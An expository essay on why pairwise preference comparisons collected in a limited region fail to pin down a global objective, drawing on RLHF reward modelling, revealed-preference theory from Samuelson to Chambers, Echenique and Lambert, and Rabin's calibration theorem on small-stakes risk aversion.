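# Why pairwise preferences gathered locally fail to specify what should be maximized globally

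## What a comparison records and what an optimizer needs

A pairwise comparison records that a person saw two options and chose one. Economists find such records in purchases and bets, psychologists collect them in laboratories, and AI companies pay people to produce them in bulk by choosing the better of two answers from a language model. The options mostly come from a limited region, such as small stakes, familiar goods, or answers an existing model gives, and comparisons within such a region are local data.

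Optimization requires a global objective, a function that scores every available option so that the highest-scoring one can be chosen. The available options usually far outnumber those anyone has compared. Building a global objective from local comparisons therefore requires assumptions about the rest, and the final choice can depend more on those assumptions than on the comparisons.

A pairwise comparison records only a question, two answers and which answer the person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from several language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The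 comparison omits the reason for that preference (the right name, the caution, perhaps just the length), its strength, and any opinion on a third answer, even if whoever collected the data also asked about them.

People collect comparisons, even though each one records little, because they are easy to give. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) points out that ordering two answers takes less effort than giving each an exact score, and that the worse answer serves as a baseline for judging the better one. A person who ranks ten answers also supplies 45 pairs at once.

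### Order, size and identification

A utility function gives preferred options higher numbers. Suppose George prefers A to B and B to C. The scores 9, 8 and 1 represent his preferences, and so do 9, 2 and 1. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility function is ordinal, and any other function that keeps the order represents the same preferences. The economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced ordinal utility in 1906, and it is sufficient for the theory of consumer choice under certainty. If the sizes of the differences matter too, the utility function is cardinal, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

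The sizes of the scores start to matter when there is risk. Suppose George can have either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. If A, B and C score 9, 8 and 1, the toss averages 5 and B scores 8, so he should take B. If they score 9, 2 and 1, the toss still averages 5 but B scores only 2, so he should gamble. His choices among A, B and C fit both sets of scores, so they don't show whether he would gamble.

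Economists treat this as a problem of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from "observationally equivalent alternatives". Data identify an answer if an unlimited amount of them would be compatible with only that answer. Whether they do depends on the question. George's choices identify his favourite among the three options, but not his attitude to the coin toss. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about machines that learn objectives from people. Several objectives can fit infinite data equally well, which is harmless if they all lead to the same outcome in the application at hand.

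### From choices to a trained model

The best-known use of comparisons in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became prominent with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) now describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good examples and training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on demonstrations of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people record which they prefer. The developers use these records to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score meant to predict human choices. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model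 with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

To connect scores with choices, they need a theory of how people choose, and nearly everybody uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of five points more than 99%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each record, the developers compute the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice, and training lowers the average of these values. The value is 0.31 for a choice the model gave 73% and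 1.31 for one it gave 27%.

The formula also converts choice frequencies into differences in score. If people choose A over B three times out of four, A's score must exceed B's by the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the sizes of the differences can be recovered from a judge who errs in the way the formula describes, because such a judge errs more often when two options are close. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the options, so the cardinal information in a reward model comes from an assumption about human mistakes. Skalse and colleagues add that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and fails for many other forms.

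Choices cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the difference between any two of those answers unchanged, so every predicted choice stays the same. Rawat gives the example of deciding whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, the true scores are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. The scores that Rawat recovers from the optimized decision rule are 0.2391 and −1.2609. Both are 0.7609 lower than the true scores, but the gap between them is still 1.5.

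Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift also leaves the best policy for that prompt unchanged, so it is harmless for a model that only chooses among answers to one prompt. But it can mislead anyone who compares scores across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code. Those comparisons don't determine how a poem's score relates to a program's.

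In the last step, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much the new model's answer probabilities differ from the old model's. We can estimate it by sampling many answers from the new model, dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the old model spread its answers evenly over ten possibilities and the new one always gives the same one of the ten, that answer has become ten times as probable, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

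The number β sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety in the answers and keeps the model close to the region where the reward model is accurate. Developers who use it for these reasons thereby concede that their reward model is accurate only locally. Under the best policy with this penalty, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score/β). A small β lets the scores dominate, but an answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its score.

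Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It solves that last formula for the score and uses the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities in place of the score. Developers can then train the language model directly on the recorded choices, with the same Bradley–Terry likelihood.

### Two functions that fit the same choices

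Suppose the options are numbers from 0 to 10, such as doses of a medicine, and all the comparisons are between options from 0 to 3. Two possible utility functions are u(x) = x and v(x), which equals x up to 3 and 6 − x beyond that, so v peaks at x = 3 and then falls.

Between 0 and 3, u and v are identical, so they predict the same Bradley–Terry frequency for every recorded comparison. Under either function, people pick 3 over 1 in 88% of cases. A million more comparisons from the same range would not distinguish them. But u is largest at 10, where v is −4. If v is the true function, an optimizer that maximizes u will choose an option worse than any that people compared, including 0.

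A few comparisons in the right place would show whether people's utility is u or v. Asked to choose between 3 and 4, people whose utility is u pick 4 in 73% of cases, while people whose utility is v pick it in 27%. It is obvious where to ask on a short line of numbers, but not among the possible answers of a language model. Chaudhari and colleagues mention a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which allows about 10^450 possible answers of a hundred tokens each. Most of these are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to survey.

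The KL penalty helps up to a point. Suppose a starting model chooses option 3 in 99.9% of cases and option 10 in the other 0.1%, and developers optimize it for u with β = 1. Option 10 scores seven points higher under u, which multiplies its odds by about 1,100, so the new model chooses it 52% of the time. The average value under v drops from 2.99 to −0.66. With β = 2, the new model chooses option 10 only 3% of the time, and the average stays near 2.8. The right β depends on how wrong u is outside the data, and comparisons between 0 and 3 contain no information about that.

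### An open objective and a wrong assumption

The data in the example don't determine the objective on their own. If an analyst also assumes that utility is linear, r(x) = a × x, the recorded frequencies fix a at exactly 1, and u is the only possible answer. If the true utility is v, the assumption has led the analyst to the wrong answer, and the data can't reveal the error because the line fits every comparison perfectly.

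Neural networks make no such explicit assumption and rely instead on inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some fits over others. Chaudhari and colleagues note that many reward models can fit the same feedback perfectly and that almost all of them are wrong on cases it doesn't cover. The model that training produces depends on this bias. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the bias mostly determines the learned objective when a system's situations in use differ greatly from those in training.

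An assumption can also fail within the range of the data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies judges who do not notice everything. Suppose one of two answers contains a subtle factual error. One judge in ten spots the error and rejects that answer, while the others effectively choose at random. The correct answer wins 55% of the votes, which Bradley–Terry converts to a score gap of 0.2. Now suppose every judge notices tone and 70% prefer the friendlier of two answers, which gives a gap of 0.85. The fitted scores give friendliness about four times the weight of accuracy, although every judge who saw the error rejected the answer containing it.

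Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. No single score can represent such a cycle, so the result is good evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. It is weaker evidence that attention causes the cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons, and voters with different but consistent tastes can also produce them.

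When the objective is undetermined because the comparisons miss some region, collecting comparisons from that region can settle it. But if the assumption about how people choose is wrong, more comparisons of the same sort only make the wrong answer more precise, so researchers have to test the assumption itself.

### Four ways for data to be local

Preference data can be local in the sense that they are limited to small stakes. Someone who turns down a coin toss over a hundred dollars has made a choice about that sum, but an adviser managing their life savings needs to know their preferences about much larger sums.

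They can also be local in the options shown, as in the example of u and v. Coverage is the usual word for the extent to which the compared options include those the optimizer may later choose. For language models, Chaudhari and colleagues split coverage into the share of possible prompts that received feedback and, for those prompts, the share of possible answers that did. Both shares are extremely small in practice.

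Comparisons are also limited by time. A judge reads a piece of advice for a minute and votes, but the consequences of following it may take months to appear.

In RLHF, the comparisons also depend on which model produced the answers. Usually both answers in a pair come from the starting model or one close to it. Training then changes the model, so the answers users see become less like the ones used to build the reward. Many companies collect feedback in several rounds, which lets them compare the new model's answers, but the judges still vote after a minute's reading, usually on questions where they have little to lose.

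## Consumer purchases and the recovery of preferences

Economists faced the problem of local data long before anyone trained a reward model. They wanted to know what consumers prefer, but they could observe only what consumers bought at the prices and incomes that happened to occur. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand only on such observations. Economists had by then stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, but Samuelson complained that even their most modern work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

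Economists refer to Paul Samuelson's alternative as revealed preference. If a consumer buys one basket of goods when another costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from consumers' choices whether a change in prices had left them better off.

A single purchase amounts to many pairwise comparisons, because the consumer chooses one basket over every other basket within the budget. But it does not directly show how the chosen basket compares with those the consumer could not afford.

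### Utility from a complete demand function

Suppose an economist knows George's demand function, which describes what George would buy at every combination of prices and income. Economists call the task of recovering a utility function from it the integrability problem, because it involves integrating differential equations.

Say George buys only bread and cheese, and always spends half his money on each. Bread costs p per kilo and cheese costs q. Let e be the lowest cost of keeping George at some fixed level of well-being. If the price of bread rises slightly, e rises by the increase times the amount of bread he buys, which is e/(2p). The same reasoning applies to cheese, so

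de/dp = e/(2p) and de/dq = e/(2q).

The solution is e = k√(pq), where k is larger for higher levels of well-being. A basket with b kilos of bread and c kilos of cheese reaches level k if it costs at least k√(pq) at every pair of prices. Its cost is never less than 2√(bc) × √(pq), so it reaches the level if 2√(bc) is at least k. George therefore ranks baskets by b × c.

Some demand functions don't come from any utility function. Samuelson gave conditions under which one does in 1950, and Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa gave more general ones in 1971. The best known condition is symmetry. If a consumer receives compensation for lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of bread must change their purchases of cheese by as much as an equal rise in the price of cheese changes their purchases of bread.

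Even a complete demand function can fail to identify the preferences behind it. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, used an example of this by Lloyd Shapley. A year later, Mas-Colell proved that any preferences that fit a growing series of purchases converge to the consumer's true ones if the prices eventually come close to every possible price. The proof also assumes that demand does not react too sharply to income and that it meets a condition at the boundary.

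### Three weeks of shopping

Nobody has data on a complete demand function, so the economist Sydney Afriat asked in 1967 what a finite list of purchases can show about a consumer's preferences. Suppose we observe George for three weeks. In week 1 bread costs $1 a kilo and cheese $2, and he buys 4 kilos of bread and 2 of cheese, written (4, 2). In week 2 bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and he buys (2, 4). In week 3 both cost $1, and he buys (3, 3). The table gives the cost of each basket in each week.

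| | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $8, bought | $10 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $10 | $8, bought | $9 |
| Week 3 | $6 | $6 | $6, bought |

In week 3 George could have bought either of the other baskets for the same money, so he likes (3, 3) at least as much as both. In weeks 1 and 2 he could not afford either of the baskets he bought in the other weeks. His purchases are therefore consistent.

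The consumer's purchases would be inconsistent if he had bought (5, 1) in week 3. That basket cost the same as (4, 2) that week, so he would have revealed that he likes it at least as much. But in week 1 he spent $8 on (4, 2) when (5, 1) cost only $7. He could have bought (5, 1) and something extra, so he must strictly prefer (4, 2).

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) excludes such cycles, however long, if at least one of the preferences in them is strict. Anyone who maximizes a utility function that increases with every good obeys it. Afriat proved that the converse also holds. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), gives his theorem as an equivalence. Purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them, and exactly when there are numbers U and positive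 numbers λ, one of each per purchase, such that

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t)

for every pair of purchases s and t. U_t is the utility of basket t, and λ_t is roughly the value of an extra dollar in week t. A computer can check for such numbers by linear programming, even in large datasets.

For George, we can set U to 8, 8 and 9 and λ to 1, 1 and 1.5. With s = 3 and t = 1, for example, the inequality becomes 9 ≤ 8 + 1 × (9 − 8), which holds. The numbers also provide a utility function. For any basket, we compute the right-hand side of the inequality for each of the three weeks and take the smallest result. Here that gives

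g(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c.

This function fits all three purchases, and so does f(b, c) = b × c, the function behind George's complete demand. (Under g, some other affordable baskets tie with his purchases in weeks 1 and 2, which Afriat's definition allows. Curving the flat parts of g slightly would remove the ties.) But f and g rank baskets further away differently. For example, f scores (3, 3) above (12, 0.5), a basket of mostly bread, by 9 to 6, while g scores it below, by 9 to 13.

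Afriat's theorem still assumes that some small change to George's basket would always please him more. Without this assumption, a constant utility function, which makes all baskets equally good, would fit any purchases. The theorem also implies that if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases at fixed prices, a concave one does too, so such purchases cannot refute economists who assume concavity for convenience.

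### Baskets that George never bought

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for either. The method finds every answer that keeps the data consistent, which usually gives a range.

Suppose we want to know how much cheese George would need, along with a given amount of bread, to be as well off as with (4, 2). With 5 kilos of bread, he needs at least 1.5 kilos of cheese, because in week 1 he could have bought that much bread with any smaller amount of cheese for under $8. He needs at most 2 kilos, because (5, 2) has the same amount of cheese as (4, 2) and more bread. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

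| Bread | Least cheese | Most cheese | Under f | Under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kilos | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 kilos | 1.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 kilos | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 8 kilos | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bounds meet at the basket he bought. If he has 8 kilos of bread, we know only that he needs no more than 2 kilos of cheese, and we would know that even without the week 1 prices.

Forecasts of his purchases widen in the same way. Suppose bread costs $1, cheese has a new price, and George has exactly enough money for (3, 3). If cheese costs $1.50, he has $7.50, and consistency requires him to buy at least 3 but less than 6 kilos of bread. Buying (6, 1) would be inconsistent because he chose (4, 2) over it in week 1, when both cost $8, and (4, 2) now costs only $7. If cheese costs $4, he could buy anything from 3 to 15 kilos of bread, and at $10, anything from 3 to 33. Both upper limits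 would take his entire budget.

Suppose an assistant does George's shopping when cheese costs $4. If it maximizes f, it buys 7.5 kilos of bread and almost 1.9 of cheese. If it maximizes g, it spends all $15 on bread. The function g fits George's purchases over the three weeks perfectly, but if f is his true utility function, a basket with no cheese is worth zero to him, less than anything he bought in those weeks.

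Later economists narrowed the bounds by adding other evidence. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008) combines revealed preference with estimates of how purchases change with income. It also measures how far tastes would have to shift to explain inconsistent purchases, which matters because Afriat's test assumes that tastes don't change from week to week. But *A Nonparametric Revealed Preference Approach to Measuring the Value of Environmental Quality* points out that the tightness of such bounds depends on how close the new prices are to those already observed.

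### Learning an ordering from pairs

A consumer chooses among all the purchases a budget allows, whereas laboratory experiments and RLHF usually offer two options at a time. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017; published in *Econometrica* in 2021) studies choices between two options. An experimenter, Alice, shows a subject, Bob, a series of pairs, and he must choose exactly one option from each. She wants to learn how he ranks all the options, including those she never shows him.

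If Bob chooses x over y, he may strictly prefer x, or he may be indifferent and have picked x only because he had to choose. Indifference among all options therefore fits any choices he makes. To exclude it, Chambers and colleagues require preferences to be locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options as close as we like to x and y such that the one near x is strictly better than the one near y. Bob may still be indifferent between particular options, but some small change to one of them must break the tie.

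Local strictness is not enough to recover Bob's preference. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and the smallest number Alice has offered is 0.01. Consider a utility function that starts at 1 for option 0, drops to 0 at 0.005, and then climbs steadily to 1 at option 1. It is locally strict and correctly ranks every pair Alice has offered, but it rates 0, Bob's least favourite option, as highly as 1, his favourite. Alice can rule out this function by offering smaller numbers, but another with a narrower drop will fit. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever Bob's true preference, some locally strict preferences fit each of Alice's growing experiments perfectly and yet converge to complete indifference.

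Alice therefore has to restrict the preferences she considers to a closed set, one that contains the limit of any converging sequence of its members. For baskets of goods, she can do this by assuming that Bob prefers more of everything and that his preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity. In the example with numbers, assuming that more is better rules out the function with the drop. She could instead assume that he maximizes expected utility, or that his utility rises at a rate between two fixed positive bounds.

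The options Alice offers must also be dense in the whole space, which means that every neighbourhood of every possible option, however small, eventually contains one she has offered. She must eventually ask Bob to compare every pair of these options. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if Alice picks a preference from her set after each answer that fits all the answers so far, her picks converge to Bob's true preference, whichever of the fitting preferences she picks.

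A second theorem allows Bob to make mistakes. Alice draws the options in each pair at random and independently, from a distribution with full support, so every region of the space has some chance of appearing. Ties must have probability zero, and Bob must be more likely to choose the option he prefers than the other. Alice picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of his answers, and her estimate converges in probability to his true preference.

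This result strongly supports learning from comparisons. Alice doesn't need to know how often Bob errs or how his errors depend on the options, whereas the Bradley–Terry model specifies both. With these weaker assumptions she learns only the order of the options, but that is enough to find the best one. If the options include lotteries, the order also reflects his attitude to risk. Pairwise comparisons can even reveal more than purchases do. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the work, notes that direct comparisons would distinguish the preferences in Shapley's example.

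Alice does not have to be sure that Bob has a stable preference. The earlier version shows that, under some technical conditions, as the answers accumulate, either no preference that favours more of everything eventually fits them, or the ones that still fit become arbitrarily similar.

Convergence can be slow, however. For expected utility over d prizes, the number of answers that Chambers and colleagues guarantee is enough grows as 1/error raised to a power of at least 8(d − 1). With three prizes, halving the allowed error multiplies that number by about 65,000. This is an upper bound, so Alice may need far fewer answers in practice.

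Recovering a particular utility function is also harder than recovering an ordering. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that utility functions can fit larger and larger datasets yet converge to something other than the true function, even when theory implies that the true one is unique. For payoffs in money, the paper finds that assuming "more is better" again solves the problem. If Alice can recover Bob's preferences over uncertain payments, she can then also recover the parts of his utility function, such as his beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

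### Where the proof needs distant options

The proof shows why both theorems depend on coverage. Suppose two different locally strict preferences both fit all of Bob's answers. Then for some options x and y, the first preference ranks x strictly above y and the second ranks y strictly above x. Because the preferences are continuous, they also disagree about any options close enough to x and y. Alice's options are dense, so they include an a that close to x and a b that close to y, and she eventually asks Bob to choose between a and b. Whatever he answers contradicts one of the two preferences, so they can't both fit all of his answers.

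The argument needs an a near x, and there may be none if all of Alice's pairs come from one region and x lies outside it. Suppose she offers George only baskets with at most 5 kilos of bread and 5 of cheese. His preferences might follow f = b × c. Or bread beyond the fifth kilo might mostly go stale, so that his preferences follow h, which equals b × c up to 5 kilos of bread and 5c + 0.1 × (b − 5) beyond that. Both functions are continuous and increase with both goods, so "more is better" excludes neither, and they agree on every basket Alice offers. But they rank (20, 1) and (3, 3) differently, because (20, 1) scores 20 under f and 6.5 under h, while (3, 3) scores 9 under both. To find out which basket George prefers, Alice would have to offer him one with more than 5 kilos of bread.

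The full-support condition fails if baskets with more than 5 kilos of bread have no chance of appearing. More data then cannot separate f from h, just as more comparisons of low doses could not separate u from v. In theory, giving such baskets even a tiny probability would be enough to separate f from h, though Alice might wait a long time for one to appear.

### Assumptions that extend local answers

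Alice can still recover a whole ordering from local comparisons if she knows enough about its form. Expected utility is the clearest case. Chambers and colleagues point out that their convergence theorem holds for all lotteries even if Alice offers only lotteries from a small region, as long as the region has some extent in every direction and she covers it densely. This is because an expected-utility maximizer trades off probabilities at the same rate everywhere.

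George's choices among A, B and C, for example, did not show whether he would take B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. Suppose Alice starts with a lottery that gives each of the three about a one-third chance. She takes 2 percentage points of probability from B and finds that moving 0.9 of them to A and 1.1 to C exactly compensates George. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then B has utility 0.9/2 = 0.45. The coin toss has utility 0.5, so Alice predicts that he will choose it, although she never offered him a certain outcome or anything close to one.

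That prediction assumes that George maximizes expected utility. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people give certainty a special value. If George is one of them, he may take B instead, and his answers near the even lottery might not reveal this preference for certainty. A functional form can fit local choices well and still imply absurd choices at larger stakes.

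Alice might assume that George's preferences are homothetic, meaning that his ranking of two baskets stays the same when she multiplies both by the same number. She can then divide (20, 1) and (3, 3) by four and ask him to choose between (5, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), which both lie in her region. He picks the first, so she concludes that he wants the 20 kilos of bread, but she is wrong if bread goes stale. Dziewulski and colleagues note that Varian worked out in 1983 what purchases must look like if preferences are homothetic, so economists can test the assumption. But George's choices inside Alice's region would pass any such test, because h and f are identical there.

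Assuming homothetic preferences also helps only with the size of baskets. Both f and g are homothetic, so the assumption doesn't rule out either, and George's three purchases don't show how he feels about baskets that are nearly all bread. The earlier version of the paper by Chambers and colleagues notes the same limitation. If Alice assumes a narrower class of preferences, she can ask about fewer options, but she still has to cover that smaller set densely.

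A stronger assumption would be that George's utility has the form b^a × c^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. He would then spend the share a of his money on bread at any prices, and any one of his three purchases would show that a is one half, so the forecasts would be exact. With cheese at $10 and a budget of $33, he would buy 16.5 kilos of bread. Without this assumption, any amount from 3 to 33 kilos would be consistent with his past purchases.

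## Small bets and what they imply about large ones

Alice could extend George's local answers to all lotteries because she assumed expected utility. Economists have long used the same assumption to explain why people are cautious with money. They assume that people rank gambles by the average utility of the wealth they would end up with, and that utility is concave, meaning an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before it. Under these assumptions, George turns down a fair coin toss because the dollars he might lose matter more to him than the dollars he might win.

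Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that explaining aversion to small bets by concave utility of wealth has an absurd consequence. Suppose George would refuse a coin toss that would lose him $10 or win him $11, whatever his wealth. If he maximizes expected utility and his utility is concave in wealth, he must also refuse a coin toss that would lose him $100 or win him any sum, however large. Refusing the first bet is unremarkable, but hardly anyone would turn down a coin toss that could cost them $100 or make them a billionaire.

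### How fast marginal utility has to fall

Let u(w) be George's utility when he has w dollars, and let u′(w) be his marginal utility, the value to him of a little more money, per dollar. He refuses the small bet only if the gain would add no more utility than the loss would take away:

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

Marginal utility never rises with wealth. Each of the 11 dollars he could gain is therefore worth at least u′(w + 11), and each of the 10 he could lose is worth at most u′(w − 10), so

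11 × u′(w + 11) ≤ 10 × u′(w − 10).

The two levels of wealth are $21 apart, so George's marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its value over those $21. He refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so it falls by at least the same proportion over each additional $21. By the time he is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to him now.

We can now put a limit on what any gain is worth to him. If an extra dollar is worth one unit today, the first $21 he gains is worth at most 21 units, the next $21 at most 21 × 10/11, and so on. Added up without end, this gives

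21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 21 × 11 = 231.

Each further $21 he loses lowers his utility by more than the last. The first lowers it by at least 21 units, the second by at least 21 × 11/10, and a total loss of $165 by at least 234. No gain, however large, could raise his utility by that much, so he refuses any even bet that could cost him $165.

Rabin's bound of $100 is tighter, and comparing whole blocks of $11 can lower it to $88. George's refusal means that the next $11 is worth no more to him than the last $10 he has, and that $10 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $11 he has. Each block is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the block below it, so the same fall in value takes $11 instead of $21. All possible gains together are worth at most 10 times the last $11 he has, while the $88 he could lose is worth more than 11 times that block.

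Rabin also tabulated what other refusals imply. Someone who always turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $125 must also turn down any 50-50 bet that could lose $600, however large the possible gain. If the refused gain is $110, the same is true of bets that could lose $1,000, and if it is $105, of bets that could lose $2,000. Someone who always refuses a gain of $101, which gives up an average profit of only 50 cents, must turn down every 50-50 bet that could cost $10,000.

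### Refusals over a limited range of wealth

Nobody has observed a person refusing a bet at every level of wealth. Rabin therefore made a second table, which assumes only that the person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever they have less than $300,000. With $290,000, this person must still refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

About 90 blocks of $110 fit between $290,000 and $300,000. The value of a dollar falls by a factor of 10/11 with each block, so at $300,000 it is less than a five-thousandth of what it was at $290,000. Even if it never falls again, the millions above $300,000 are worth at most about 2,400 of the dollars the person has now. The first $10,000 of gains adds at most 1,100, for a total of no more than about 3,500. Losing $2,000 costs the equivalent of at least 5,000 such dollars, because each block lost is worth more than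 the last.

The theorem is conditional, so a defender of expected utility can accept the proof but deny its premise that people refuse the small bet over a range of wealth. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006) make this argument in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*. Refusing a bet over a range of wealth requires a minimum degree of risk aversion. They compare that minimum with empirical estimates and find that the paradox appears only at degrees of risk aversion that the evidence does not support.

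The logarithm of wealth, a common utility function, illustrates their point. With this function, George refuses to risk $100 for $110 only while he has less than $1,100. Above that he takes the bet, so the chain of falling marginal utilities never starts. But this defends the theory only if people with more than $1,100 do take such bets. If George has $50,000 and refuses, the logarithm mispredicts his choice on the small bet, regardless of what it implies about bets involving millions.

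Safra and Segal (2006) show in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that a much shorter range is enough. Suppose a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at their present wealth and at every level up to $20,000 above it. They must then refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. They must also refuse to pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million, whose average payoff is $100.

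Refusing the small bet throughout a range below the person's present wealth has equally strange consequences. If the range is $30,000, the person must turn down a gamble that pays $1 million in 1,699 cases out of 1,700 and costs $30,000 in the other. These results weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a person who refuses the small bet across even $20,000 of wealth is far more cautious than someone with logarithmic utility would be.

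### Wealth and changes in wealth

Rabin's explanation was that people judge gains and losses relative to their current position (reference dependence) and give losses more weight (loss aversion). Rabin and Thaler (2001) presented the argument to a wider audience of economists in *Anomalies* and concluded that the curvature of utility over wealth cannot plausibly explain most of the caution people show.

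Suppose George counts a dollar lost twice as heavily as a dollar gained. He then refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whether he has $5,000 or $500,000, but he accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,500. Rabin's derivation treats a refusal at $50,000 and another at $50,210 as evidence about two points on one utility curve. If George always measures from what he has now, both refusals are evidence only about how he values small gains and losses, and they imply nothing about how he values larger ones.

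Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, object that none of this counts against expected utility as such. Its axioms concern preferences over lotteries and don't specify whether the prizes are levels of wealth or amounts of income. In their example, a gain of y dollars has utility y^0.9 when y is at least 1, and a loss of y dollars has utility 0.1 − 0.9y. A person with this function maximizes expected utility and has no special aversion to losses.

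On an even bet, this person will risk $100 only if they could gain at least about $149, so at every level of wealth they refuse to risk $100 to gain $110. But they will risk $1,680 to gain $3,412, and $20,000 to gain $53,470. If their utility depended on final wealth, someone who always refused the $110 bet would also have to refuse any even bet on which they could lose $1,680, however large the possible gain.

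The disagreement is partly about terminology. Rabin and Thaler treat utility of income as a departure from expected utility theory, while Cox and Sadiraj treat it as a version of that theory. Under either classification, predicting large choices from small ones requires deciding what utility is a function of, and refusals of one small bet are not enough to determine that.

Cox and Sadiraj's second argument is a stronger challenge to Rabin's remedy. Suppose that for every sum above $100, George prefers the sum for certain to an even chance of $100 less or $110 more. He can't lose anything in these choices, so loss aversion plays no part. Yet if he maximizes expected utility with a function that is concave over gains, he must prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any larger amount, however large.

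They show that similar refusals create the same problem for cumulative prospect theory, the best-known theory with reference dependence. It transforms probabilities as well as payoffs, but its value function is also concave over gains. They conclude that, depending on which small bets people refuse, the calibration argument either leaves expected utility in general intact or also counts against many of its rivals.

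### Theories beyond expected utility

Safra and Segal extended Rabin's result to many theories that still define outcomes as final wealth but don't average utilities by probability, so the value of an outcome can depend on the rest of the lottery. If the preferences are smooth, however, they resemble expected utility for small changes to any one lottery, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. Each lottery then has its own local utility function, and refusing a small bet shows how strongly one of these functions bends.

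To link refusals at different levels of wealth, Safra and Segal need an assumption about how the local functions are related. One such assumption is that people become no less averse to risk as the lottery they face improves. With this assumption or one of three alternatives, a large class of theories implies almost the same absurd refusals. Safra and Segal call the experimental evidence on the first assumption inconclusive, so their extension also relies on something that small bets alone don't establish.

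Theories with a kink in the local utility functions allow caution about small bets without requiring extreme caution about large ones. In one of Safra and Segal's examples, a person refuses even-odds bets that risk $100 for a gain below $200 but accepts every even-odds bet whose gain is more than twice the loss. The kink makes the person cautious about small bets, so the rest of the function doesn't have to bend sharply.

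The kink may not explain why people refuse small bets when they also face other risks. Someone whose house or pension could gain or lose thousands of dollars this year doesn't know which side of the kink they will end up on, and winning or losing another $100 changes little. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) reviews work suggesting that many theories explain the refusal of small bets only if people judge each bet in isolation, a habit called narrow framing.

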